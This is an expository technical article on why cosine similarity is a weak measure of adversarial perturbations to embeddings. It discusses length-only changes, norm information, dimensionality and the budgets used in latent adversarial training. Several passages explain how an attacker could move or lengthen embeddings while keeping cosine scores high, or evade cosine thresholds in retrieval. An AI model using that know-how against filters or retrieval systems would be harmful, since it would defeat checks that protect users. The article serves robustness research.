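# Limits of cosine similarity as a measure of adversarial perturbations in embedding spaces

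## What is cosine similarity, and what is it asked to show about an adversarial perturbation?

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the vectors agree in direction. Machine-learning researchers mostly use it to compare embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent a text, an image or part of one. Researchers who study attacks on these models compare the embedding of an input before and after someone tampers with it, and draw conclusions about the attack from the cosine similarity.

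### Embeddings and perturbations

An embedding is an ordered list of numbers that a model, called an encoder, computes from an input. The encoder is trained so that inputs with related content tend to get nearby embeddings. In many systems, another component, the task head, turns the embedding into an output such as a class ("spam" or "not spam"). An embedding has a direction and a length, like an arrow. The length, or Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the norm of (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5.

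An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen to make a model fail, and the model under attack is called the victim model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, such as a stop sign that a vision system misclassified as a speed limit sign. NIST says the modified sample resembles the original, for instance by some distance metric, but doesn't specify which metric.

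Research on image classifiers has a common definition of a successful adversarial perturbation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public benchmark of these classifiers, defines a perturbation δ of an image x as successful if δ belongs to an allowed set Δ and the classifier's top-ranked class for x + δ differs from the correct label y. Researchers usually choose Δ so that no perturbation in it changes the true label. One of the benchmark's standard settings for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its range.

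Perturbations can be added to a model's input or directly to its embeddings, but most attackers control only the input. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), for example, describes an attack that adds a small signal δ to an audio recording. The attack searches for a δ that shifts the speech model's internal representation, with two penalties to keep δ small and hard to hear. The attacker changes the embedding only indirectly, through the encoder's response to the altered sound.

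The alternative is to add the change directly to an embedding. Words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, added small worst-case vectors to a classifier's word embeddings during training. They noted that the perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and that an outside attacker would presumably have no access to that layer, so they proposed the method as a way to stabilise training, not as a defence. Because they limited the norm of each added vector, a model could make the perturbations negligible by learning embeddings with enormous norms. They rescaled the embeddings to prevent this.

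Later work uses the same construction. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds norm-limited changes to a language model's input embeddings so that the model retains earlier tasks while learning new ones. A measurement in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that such changes can be much smaller than any word substitution. Among the 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a small language model, the closest two differ by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differ most, while the perturbations under study reach only 0.001 to 0.002 in any coordinate.

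When a perturbation is applied to the input, the cosine score measures how the encoder responds to it. When the perturbation is added to an embedding instead, a score computed at the same layer measures the perturbation itself, before later layers process it.

### The formula and its relatives

To compute the cosine similarity of vectors a and b, one multiplies their matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by both norms:

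cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product, or sum of products, is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both norms are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. If either vector consists only of zeros, the cosine is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

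The two usual alternatives, the dot product and the Euclidean distance ‖a − b‖, depend on length as well as direction. Doubling b to (8, 6) doubles the dot product to 48 and increases the distance from about 1.41 to about 5.39, but the cosine stays at 0.96.

When every vector has norm 1, these differences vanish. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2cos(a, b),

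because both squared norms equal 1 and the dot product then equals the cosine. Scaling the example vectors to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) confirms it: the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and 2 − 2 × 0.96 is also 0.08. Since the distance falls whenever the cosine rises, both put any collection of pairs in the same order of closeness.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show this equivalence in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. For image encoders with unit-length embeddings, they built one robustness metric from cosine similarity and another from Euclidean distance, proved that the distance metric is the square root of the cosine metric, and left out the distance results as redundant. The choice between cosine similarity and Euclidean distance matters only when embedding norms vary.

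### How cosine became the default

*Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) traces the practice of ignoring vector length to the SMART retrieval system of the 1970s, which represented each document by how often each term occurred in it. A long article has larger counts than a short note on the same subject, so Euclidean distance would place them far apart. Dividing each vector by its norm removes the effect of document length and keeps the relative frequencies of the terms.

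Researchers kept using cosine similarity for word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, and contrastive training later made it part of how encoders are trained. The encoder receives matched pairs, such as two altered copies of one photograph in SimCLR or a picture and its caption in OpenAI's CLIP. The training loss rewards a high cosine within each pair and a low cosine between inputs that do not belong together. This is a much better reason than custom to compare the finished embeddings by cosine, because training adjusted that same quantity. By April 2025, You notes, OpenAI's embedding models and Google's current text-embedding models returned vectors scaled to norm 1, though many other providers supplied unscaled ones.

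Cosine similarity became an established measure because it worked well for ranking ordinary documents, words and images. Attackers had not produced those inputs by searching for the encoder's weak points.

### Four uses in adversarial work

Studies of adversarial perturbations use cosine similarity to filter perturbations by their effect on meaning, to measure how far they move an embedding, and to define optimisation objectives and decision rules.

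The filter addresses a problem specific to text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, observe that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so an attack on a text model needs some other sense in which the altered version is still "the same". Many researchers require a minimum cosine between the embeddings of the two versions. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, give the example of a spam email warning that the recipient's account has been compromised. A version that says the account is "in danger" evades their classifier and has a cosine of 0.992 with the original. A string of nonsense letters scores 0.735, which is surprisingly high. The nonsense also achieves a lower, and therefore better, value of the attacker's loss function (0.443 against 0.869),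 but it would not work as a scam. A minimum cosine of, say, 0.9 excludes it. This example covers only one email and does not test the threshold.

The filter often uses a different model from the victim. In *One Word is Enough* (2026), the victim is a neural ranker that orders search results, and an attack succeeds if the altered document rises in the ranking. The Universal Sentence Encoder provides the similarity score, and the attacker wants both success and similarity to be high. We call an encoder used this way the scoring encoder.

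Cosine similarity is meant to show how far a perturbation has moved a representation. Liu and colleagues test six image encoders from the CLIP and DINO v2 families on nine kinds of ordinary edit, such as JPEG compression and changes of brightness. Their score is the lowest cosine similarity between any two versions of the same picture. They judge the encoders generally non-robust and find that average classification accuracy on the edited pictures is roughly a linear function of the score. This is good evidence that cosine similarity predicts harm from everyday edits, but no adversary selected those edits, and an adversary would look for perturbations that don't fit the linear relationship.

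*CDAE* (2026) describes a similar procedure for sentences, averaging the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed versions. Comparing raw values across embedding spaces can be misleading, so the evaluation also counts how often a perturbed sentence retrieves its own original as the closest match.

An attack or a defence can also optimise cosine directly. In *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) altered images to lower the cosine between the new embedding and the original one, while raising the cosine with the least similar image in the same batch. The method needs no class labels because it works on the embedding and bypasses the classification layer. They judged success by the classifier's errors, not by how low the cosine fell. The attack caused errors in 99.96% of attempts on CIFAR-10.

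*OSNIP* (2026) presents a privacy defense that disguises the embeddings of a user's prompt by lowering their cosine similarity to the originals. In a test on 1,000 prompts, the success of two attacks on the disguised embeddings fell with the cosine and was almost zero below 0.3. However, the experimenters lowered the cosine by adding more noise, so the test does not separate the effect of the angle from that of the amount of noise.

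Finally, the victim system itself can use cosine to make decisions. *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers* (2026) describes a tool that embeds the description of a cyberattack, ranks catalogued software vulnerabilities by their cosine with it, and cuts the list off at a threshold. The paper justifies using cosine by citing established practice. An attacker could change the output by rewording a description so that a relevant vulnerability falls below the threshold, whether or not the rewording changes the meaning. Retrieval and identity-verification systems that rely on cosine can be attacked in the same way.

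Whether a high cosine similarity is good for an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a study reports a cosine of 0.95 between the embeddings of an original text and its perturbed version. If the attacker needs to satisfy a filter on meaning, 0.95 is a good score because the altered text passes as faithful. If the goal was to displace the embedding, the same score suggests that the attempt mostly failed. An attacker can achieve both goals if the scoring encoder and the victim's encoder are different models, by finding a change that barely moves the embedding in the first but moves it far in the second. If one encoder serves both roles, the score can't be both high and low, so the attack depends on a small rotation of the embedding being enough to change the output.

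When cosine similarity is used as an objective or a decision rule, whether an attacker wants it higher or lower depends on the goal. Luo and colleagues' attack lowers the cosine with the original image, whereas an impostor trying to pass a face check would want to raise the cosine with somebody else's picture.

### The outcomes to hold it against

A cosine score compares two vectors but doesn't by itself establish whether an attack worked. Researchers usually express attack success in one of two ways.

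Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal, which may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Morris and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the altered text both fools the model and satisfies the constraints on the perturbation, such as a minimum cosine similarity. Lowering that minimum can therefore raise the success rate without any improvement in the attack.

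An attack's success rate also depends on what is counted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that, when people try to make chatbots produce harmful answers, the rate usually refers to goals achieved, not individual tries. If one success in any number of tries is enough, repetition alone raises the rate. An attack that works 10% of the time reaches its goal in about 65% of cases if the attacker gets ten independent tries.

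Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. In Croce and colleagues' strict definition, an input counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Nobody can check every perturbation for a large network, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause the model to misclassify more inputs.

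The two figures are linked for attacks that seek any wrong answer. The leading CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench list in March 2021 classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and at most 66.56% under attack. The attacks therefore overturned about 28% of its correct answers, which is their success rate among images the model originally classified correctly.

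## Which changes in an embedding does cosine similarity fail to register?

Cosine similarity does not register a change that only lengthens or shortens an embedding, and it responds weakly to other changes when they are very small or very large. Both properties follow from the formula. How much they matter depends on whether the model uses the length of its embeddings.

### Radial and sideways parts

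Any change to an embedding e splits into a radial part, which lies along e, and a sideways part, which lies at right angles to e. Let a be the radial part as a fraction of the original norm ‖e‖, positive if it lengthens the embedding and negative if it shortens it, and let b be the size of the sideways part as a fraction of the same norm. On an embedding of norm 10, a change with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 adds 2 units along e and 1 unit at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the relative size of the whole change, meaning its norm divided by ‖e‖, is r = √(a² + b²).

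The perturbed embedding extends (1 + a)‖e‖ in the original direction and b‖e‖ across it. Only the first of these contributes to the dot product with e, which is (1 + a)‖e‖². The norm of the perturbed embedding is ‖e‖√((1 + a)² + b²). Dividing the dot product by both norms cancels every ‖e‖ and leaves

cos = (1 + a) / √((1 + a)² + b²).

If b is 0 and a is greater than −1, the numerator equals the denominator and the cosine is 1, whatever the value of a. An embedding that grows to a hundred times its length scores the same as one that nobody touched. (At a = −1 the embedding shrinks to zero and the cosine is undefined. Below −1 it points the opposite way and the cosine is −1.)

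The radial part also affects how much a given sideways change lowers the cosine. For example, the embedding (3, 4) has norm 5. Adding (−2, 1.5), a purely sideways change with b = 0.5, gives (1, 5.5) and a cosine of 0.894. Adding a further (3, 4) raises a from 0 to 1 and gives (4, 9.5), which is more than twice as far from the original but has a higher cosine, 0.970. Shortening the embedding, with the same sideways change, lowers the cosine.

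| Radial part a | Sideways part b | Relative size r | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.970 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Ranking these four changes by cosine gives a very different order from ranking them by size. The largest one has the second-highest cosine.

A cosine score therefore gives only a lower bound on the size of a perturbation. The shortest change that turns e through an angle θ of up to 90 degrees has size sin θ, or √(1 − cos²θ), relative to the norm of e. If a study reports a cosine of 0.95, the embedding moved by at least 31% of its norm. It may have moved by any larger amount, because the attacker can lengthen the new embedding without changing the score.

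### When a change of length alters the output

A radial change can alter a classifier's decision. Suppose a spam filter computes w·e − 1.5, where e is a message's embedding and w is a fixed list of weights, and blocks the message if the result is positive. A message with w·e = 1 gets −0.5 and passes. If e doubles, w·e becomes 2, the result becomes 0.5 and the filter blocks the message, although the cosine between the original and doubled embeddings is exactly 1. A spammer would instead want to halve the embedding of a message that the filter blocks.

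The constant 1.5 makes this possible. Without it, doubling e would double the result but never change its sign. Even without a constant, length can affect a classifier's confidence. Suppose a head without constants gives two classes scores of 1 and 0, which softmax converts to a probability of 73% for the first class. Doubling the embedding doubles the scores to 2 and 0, which raises the probability to 88%. The top class stays the same, but a system that acts only above 80% confidence would now act.

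Both examples assume that the attacker can change an embedding's length without changing its direction. An attacker who controls only the input has to find a text or image that the encoder maps to a longer or shorter vector in nearly the same direction, and the cosine formula doesn't guarantee that such an input exists.

The usual defence of ignoring changes in an embedding's length is that many heads normalise their input. If a head first divides each embedding by its norm, e and 2e become the same vector, so the change in length has no effect. Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformer models, does nearly the same. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

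Ignoring length is harmless when a head divides the embedding by its norm, and it makes cosine similarity a better measure than Euclidean distance. For the earlier change with a = 1 and b = 0.5, such a head receives a vector turned by about 14 degrees. The cosine of 0.970 describes that turn exactly, while the relative size of 1.118 greatly overstates the disturbance to the head's input. Cosine similarity also misses nothing when the encoder itself returns vectors of norm 1, since their lengths never differ.

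The argument that changes in length don't matter is weaker for perturbations in the middle of a transformer. In many transformers, each layer normalises a copy of its input, computes an update from that copy, and adds the update to the original, unnormalised vector. Suppose the vector is (1, 0) and the update is (0, 1), so the layer outputs (1, 1). If an attacker doubles the vector, the normalised copy and the update stay the same, but the layer now outputs (2, 1). The cosine between the two outputs is 0.949, so a change in length alone before the layer has also become a change in direction after it. Whether length matters therefore depends on what the model does between the point of measurement and the output.

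### Why the score responds weakly to small and large changes

For a purely sideways change, a = 0 and r = b, so the formula becomes

cos = 1 / √(1 + r²).

The table gives its values, the corresponding angles, and the rate at which the cosine falls as r increases.

| Relative size r | Cosine | Angle | Fall in cosine per unit of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 5.7° | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 26.6° | 0.36 |
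| 1 | 0.707 | 45.0° | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 63.4° | 0.18 |

The rate is r/(1 + r²)^(3/2). It starts at zero, peaks at about 0.38 when r is 0.71, and then declines.

For a small perturbation perpendicular to the embedding, the cosine is approximately 1 − r²/2, where r is the perturbation's size divided by the embedding's norm. The cosine's distance from 1 therefore shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. A perturbation of 1% of the norm gives 0.99995 and one of 10% gives 0.995. Both round to 1.00 at two decimals, although the second perturbation is ten times larger. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would prefer perturbations in this range.

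For large sideways changes, the cosine is approximately 1/r, so increasing r from 10 to 20 lowers it only from 0.100 to 0.050. A purely sideways change of any size cannot bring the cosine down to 0, because the original embedding remains part of the sum. The cosine becomes negative only if the change has a radial part that reverses the embedding.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, give these properties as their reason for not using cosine to measure distortion strength. They wanted to know how much distortion a vision system's internal features can take before performance suffers, and needed a common scale for matching different kinds of distortion, such as Gaussian noise and a pattern from a trained network. An appendix explains why they chose the relative size r, which they call normalised root mean square error. A pure rescaling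 leaves the cosine at 1. For distortions at right angles to the feature, the cosine follows the formula above, and its rate of change declines as 1/r² when r is large. In agreement with this derivation, the cosine in their measurements on ImageNet classifiers drops quickly at first and then hardly distinguishes one level of distortion from another.

The right angle is an approximation that Zhao and colleagues justify for zero-mean random noise in high-dimensional spaces. An optimised perturbation may have a considerable radial part, in which case the full formula with a and b applies.

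The radial part of a change cannot be recovered from the cosine. If a change is exactly sideways, though, its size relative to the norm is r = √(1/cos² − 1), and reporting the cosine to more decimals would make this estimate more precise. Reporting the angle also makes small sideways changes easier to distinguish, since changes of 1% and 10% of the norm correspond to 0.6 and 5.7 degrees. It doesn't help with large ones, because the angle levels off as it approaches 90 degrees.

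### When norms carry information

Ignoring a vector's length is harmless if the length is noise, as it mostly was in early document-search systems. Whether length is noise in learned embeddings varies by task and has to be tested.

The most systematic comparison is by Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*. They tested cosine, the dot product and two scores that divide by only one of the two norms, in a search engine that compares a query with documents. Normalising only the query gives ‖d‖cos θ, which depends on the norm of the document embedding d, and normalising only the document gives ‖q‖cos θ, which depends on the norm of the query embedding q.

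They trained four encoders with each scoring function. Contriever, RetroMAE and E5 are based on the language model BERT, and Qwen3-Base-0.6B is a small general-purpose language model. The training data were about 82,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries with relevant passages. They tested the trained encoders on similar web searches (TREC-DL) and on three groups of less familiar tests: BEIR, a mixed set of 14 search tasks; BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning; and questions that need several documents to answer. The figures below are NDCG@10 scores, which rate the order of the first ten results from 0 to 100.

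| Test | Contriever, cosine | Contriever, query normalised | RetroMAE, cosine | RetroMAE, document normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-DL | 57.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 59.6 |
| BEIR | 41.0 | 44.0 | 38.3 | 41.2 |
| BRIGHT | 7.4 | 12.7 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| Multi-document questions | 51.4 | 57.4 | 50.7 | 55.5 |

Cosine performed worse in every row, averaged over three training runs, and the gap was largest on the unfamiliar tests. Query normalisation also improved question answering when Contriever supplied passages to a language model, which gave exactly correct answers to 40.2% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 32.3% with cosine.

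Length helped, but by much less than the largest relative gain, 72% on BRIGHT, suggests. That gain starts from a low score of 7.4 and depends on a training setting that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. Feng and Watanabe chose the value at which cosine did best on web searches. When they doubled that value in a sensitivity test with Contriever, cosine rose to 9.5 on BRIGHT, against 12.5 for query normalisation, and the gap on BEIR narrowed from 3.7 points to 0.9.

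Cosine sometimes did better. When Qwen3 was trained on the 82,000 questions, cosine beat the dot product on every group of tests, scoring 42.6 on BEIR against 15.4 for the dot product. With about 503,000 training examples, document normalisation overtook cosine on most tests, though this comparison comes from a single run. Encoders that started from random weights also did best with cosine in most cases. Apparently an encoder has to learn to make its norms useful, and some encoders never learn this.

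For a given query, ‖q‖ multiplies every document's score equally, so document normalisation and cosine rank the same embeddings identically. The gains from document normalisation must therefore come from training, in which long query vectors receive larger updates, rather than from information in the query norm at search time. Contriever trained with query normalisation scored 33.4 when the evaluation ranked documents by dot product and 27.3 when it ranked the same embeddings by cosine. The lengths of those document embeddings evidently carried information about relevance, which cosine discards. A dot-product search engine therefore also gives an attacker a reason to write passages whose embeddings have large norms.

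Feng and Watanabe use a property they call functional symmetry to explain when to expect this. A task is symmetric if the training loss and the evaluation together treat the two inputs as interchangeable. Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is symmetric, while ranking documents for a query is not. They predict that cosine similarity works best on symmetric tasks and that a measure that keeps at least one norm works best on asymmetric tasks.

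On STS-B, a benchmark of human similarity ratings for sentence pairs, Contriever's cosine scores had a rank correlation of 0.788 with the human ratings. The dot product, which keeps both norms, reached 0.784, but normalising only one of the two embeddings reduced the correlation to 0.413 or 0.371, depending on which one was normalised. For RetroMAE, the correlation was 0.749 with cosine and 0.750 with the dot product. Keeping both norms therefore worked about as well as discarding them. In tests of knowledge-graph completion, where a model fills in missing facts such as the capital of a country, cosine performed best in 14 of 16 comparisons and Euclidean distance in the other two.

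The asymmetric tasks gave the opposite result. When a classifier had to assign images to classes after seeing a few examples of each, document normalisation reached 73.1% accuracy on CLIP features and cosine reached 69.0%. On film recommendations from the larger of two MovieLens datasets, the dot product beat cosine by 5.35 to 4.61 on a ranking score at one training setting. The prediction held in all six families of tasks, which is encouraging, but the prediction is broad and the paper that proposed the rule also chose the tests.

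Comparing a text with its altered version is a symmetric task, because swapping the two does not change whether they mean the same thing. This supports using cosine similarity to filter out altered texts whose meaning has changed, at least as far as embedding length is concerned. It does not support using cosine similarity to measure a perturbation's effect on a victim model, whose own task may be asymmetric. STS-B also contains no adversarial texts.

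### Norms as a signal of certainty

In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) found that embedding norms before normalisation still track how certain the network is, even when it is trained with a cosine loss that depends only on direction.

When training adjusts an embedding to raise its cosine with another, the correction is at right angles to the embedding, because changing the embedding's length would not affect the cosine. A correction b times as long as the embedding multiplies its norm by √(1 + b²), which is always more than 1. Embeddings that receive many corrections should therefore grow longer, and the most frequent kinds of input receive the most. In a simulation with one common class and several rarer ones, the common class ended up with the largest norms. Real training follows this pattern less closely, because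 all embeddings come from the same network weights and the usual penalty on large weights pulls the norms down again.

Draganov and colleagues then trained two image encoders, SimCLR and SimSiam, on the CIFAR-10 dataset and compared the embedding norms of different sets of images. Unseen CIFAR-10 images had slightly smaller norms than the training images, and images from CIFAR-100, which contains different classes, had much smaller ones. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 images had the smaller norms.

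The researchers also grouped embeddings by norm and classified each image by its nearest neighbours. Accuracy rose steadily from the groups with small norms to those with large ones, for both encoders and on all three datasets. The neighbours were found by cosine similarity, which ignores the norm, so the norm gave information about the reliability of a classification that had not used it. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 human labels per image, people also agreed more often about images whose embeddings had larger norms.

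If a perturbation halves the norm of an image embedding without changing its direction, the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed embeddings remains 1, and a classifier based on cosine returns the same class. But the new norm may be typical of unfamiliar images, which would give someone who recorded it a reason to be suspicious. This is an inference from natural images. Draganov and colleagues did not test adversarial ones, and they leave open what a given norm guarantees about accuracy.

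The meaning of a norm also varies between models, so a researcher cannot assume that it carries over to a new encoder. You lists several interpretations from the literature, including how informative a word is and how well an image and its caption match in CLIP. Feng and Watanabe found no useful difference between the norms of matching and non-matching items in CLIP, and they found that ranking by dot product made its search results worse. The two accounts can both be true if CLIP's norms reflect some form of certainty that has little to do with which caption belongs to which picture.

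### Changing hidden states directly

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) ran a more direct test by changing only the length or only the direction of hidden states and observing what happened. Hidden states are the embeddings of each word or word fragment that a language model passes from layer to layer.

Turning a vector by ten degrees moves it farther than lengthening it by ten percent, so a difference in damage might come from the size of the displacement alone. Vardhan and Teja therefore made both changes displace a hidden state h by the same Euclidean distance δ. To change its length, they multiplied h by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, choosing at random. To change its direction, they rotated h, which keeps its norm constant, towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle whose cosine is 1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²).

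Their main model was Pythia-410M, an open 24-layer language model. They changed the hidden state at every position in the text at each of layers 8 to 15, where hidden states typically have norms between 15 and 25, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The first measure of damage was the rise in the model's next-word prediction loss, which started at 4.107 on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. The table adds the cosine that each rotation would give for a hidden state of norm 20. The cosine is 1 for every change of length in these rows.

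| Displacement δ | Cosine after rotation (norm 20) | Rise in loss, length only | Rise in loss, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 3.262 | 7.061 |

At the smallest displacement, rotation did more than 40 times as much damage as a change of length. Cosine similarity registers rotation, but a score of 0.999 gives little indication of the harm. Changes of length also matter at larger displacements. Changing only the length, by a displacement of 10, increased the loss by 3.262 while the cosine between each hidden state and its altered version stayed at 1.

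The second measure reversed the order. Vardhan and Teja gave the model 200 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the verb agreed with its subject, such as "the dogs run" and "the dogs runs", and checked which sentence it assigned the higher probability. The unaltered model assigned it to the correct sentence in 89.5% of pairs. At δ = 5 this fell to 69.1% with changes of length and only to 87.9% with rotations. At δ = 10 it was 56.0% with changes of length, close to guessing, and 77.1% with rotations. Cosine similarity does not register the changes of length, although at δ = 10 they removed most of the model's grammatical ability on this test.

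After rotations of δ = 5, the model's loss had nearly doubled, but surprisingly it still chose the right verb form almost as often as before. This grammar result comes from 200 pairs and one family of models, so it needs repeating. It may not extend to models that use RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalisation common in recent language models, because the abstract reports different patterns in them.

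Two features of the design also limit the conclusions. The displacements are equal only where the researchers apply them. At δ = 5, the rotated states were 123.8 units from the originals by the final layer and the rescaled ones 38.9, so part of the difference in loss comes from later layers amplifying the rotation more than the rescaling. The largest displacements, 15 and 20, are unsuitable for testing length alone. Subtracting 20 units from a hidden state of norm 15 reverses its direction, which gives a cosine of −1 with the original.

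Vardhan and Teja looked for the mechanism by restoring parts of the model's unperturbed computation. Restoring the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, undid 28.4% of the damage from rotations and 15.2% of the damage from changes of length. Restoring the outputs of layer normalisation undid 13.7% of the damage from rotations and 29.9% of the damage from changes of length. Most of the damage remains unexplained, but the experiment shows that changes of length still affect a model with layer normalisation inside it, contrary to what the reply about normalising heads might suggest.

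### How adversarial training sets its budget

That experiment used random directions. In latent adversarial training, developers instead search for harmful changes to hidden states and train the model to behave well despite them. The search needs a limit, or budget, on how far each hidden state may move, which recent work measures in Euclidean distance.

Many of these budgets are absolute numbers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a search with a radius of 2.0 at four depths in each of three language models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a limit of 6.0 at the input embeddings and three later layers. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), the best setting was 0.5 for Pythia-1.4B, 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5 for Qwen-2.5-3B. *Efficient Safety Alignment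 of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that larger radii in training lowered attack success rates, with diminishing returns beyond 1, and that the layer also mattered.

These radii differ by a factor of twelve, but without the norms of the hidden states we can't tell which allows the larger relative change. A radius of 2.0 allows a change of up to 10% of the hidden state's norm if that norm is 20, and up to 100% if it is 2. Norms vary between models and between layers of the same model, so the same radius may allow quite different relative changes even within one experiment.

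A perturbation budget set relative to embedding norm limits the size of a change in any direction. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes adversarial training of GPT-2 Small in which each token embedding may move by up to 0.05, 0.075 or 0.10 times the average embedding norm in the batch. For an embedding of average norm, perpendicular changes of these sizes give cosines of 0.999, 0.997 and 0.995. All three round to 1.00, although the largest budget is twice the smallest. Because the limit uses the average norm, an embedding half as long as the average may move by up to 20% of its own norm at the largest setting.

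A Euclidean limit restricts both the radial and sideways parts of a perturbation. If the perturbation's length is at most a fraction r < 1 of the hidden state's length, the cosine between the original and perturbed states is at least √(1 − r²). A limit of r = 0.3 therefore keeps the cosine at or above about 0.954. A cosine limit of 0.954 alone would not bound the Euclidean distance, because the search could lengthen the hidden state indefinitely without changing the cosine.

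## What does a given cosine value mean in a high-dimensional embedding space?

The meaning of a cosine value depends on what unrelated inputs score in the same embedding space. If embeddings spread evenly over all directions, unrelated inputs score close to 0, so a cosine of 0.3 is strong evidence that two inputs are related. If all embeddings share a large common component, unrelated inputs may score 0.9.

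### Cosine between random directions

A common complaint is that cosine similarity degrades as the number of dimensions grows. In *Surpassing Cosine Similarity for Multidimensional Comparisons*, Tessari, Yao and Hogan (2024) compared pairs of random vectors and found that their cosines clustered more tightly around a fixed value as the dimension increased. They warn that a naive investigator could judge two vectors to be very different, or very similar, purely by chance.

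The cosine between two independent, uniformly random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Rotating both directions together leaves their cosine unchanged, so we can take the first to be (1, 0, ..., 0). If we write the second as a unit vector, the cosine is its first entry. That entry's distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and each has the same average, so that average is 1/d. Since the mean is 0, the standard deviation is the square root of that average.

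| Dimensions d | Standard deviation | 0.3 in standard deviations | Chance of a score above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 3.0 | about 0.1% |
| 384 | 0.051 | 5.9 | about 1 in a billion |
| 768 | 0.036 | 8.3 | less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |

If directions are evenly spread, unrelated vectors are less likely to have a high cosine similarity in a space with more dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 could easily occur by chance in three dimensions, but in 768 it is overwhelming evidence that the vectors are related. High dimensionality alone therefore doesn't make cosine similarity useless, but a threshold chosen for one space shouldn't be reused in a space with a different number of dimensions.

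For vectors of norm 1, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance put all pairs in the same order from nearest to farthest, so neither can separate pairs that the other confuses. Switching to cosine therefore doesn't protect these vectors against the effects of high dimensions, although the researcher You credits it with softening the tendency of Euclidean distances to become nearly equal.

The d in the formula should be the number of directions in which embeddings vary substantially, which may be far smaller than their number of entries. If embeddings with 768 entries vary equally in 50 directions and hardly at all in the rest, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√50, or about 0.14. About 2% of unrelated pairs would then have a cosine above 0.3.

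Dimension matters less when a researcher compares an embedding with its own perturbed version. The cosine is 1 before any change, and a perpendicular perturbation r times as long as the embedding lowers it to 1/√(1 + r²) in any number of dimensions. Dimension does affect the cosine if the researcher fixes the size of the change per entry. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every entry of a unit-length embedding gives an r of about 0.28 and a cosine of 0.964 at 768 dimensions, and an r of 0.55 and a cosine of 0.875 at 3,072 dimensions.

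### Why surviving noise says little about attacks

The cosine between a change and the embedding is the change's radial component divided by the change's norm. For random noise, this is typically about 1/√d, or 3.6% at 768 dimensions, so nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the embedding. Zhao and colleagues used this approximation for their distortion measure.

The same calculation applies to any other fixed direction, including the one to which a classifier is most sensitive. Suppose an embedding in 768 dimensions has norm 10, and the classifier changes its answer once the embedding moves 1 unit in a particular direction perpendicular to it. Random noise of norm 5 lowers the cosine to about 0.894 but typically moves the embedding only 0.18 units in that direction. It would change the classifier's answer roughly once in a hundred million tries. An attacker who knows the direction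 needs a change of norm 1, which leaves the cosine at 0.995.

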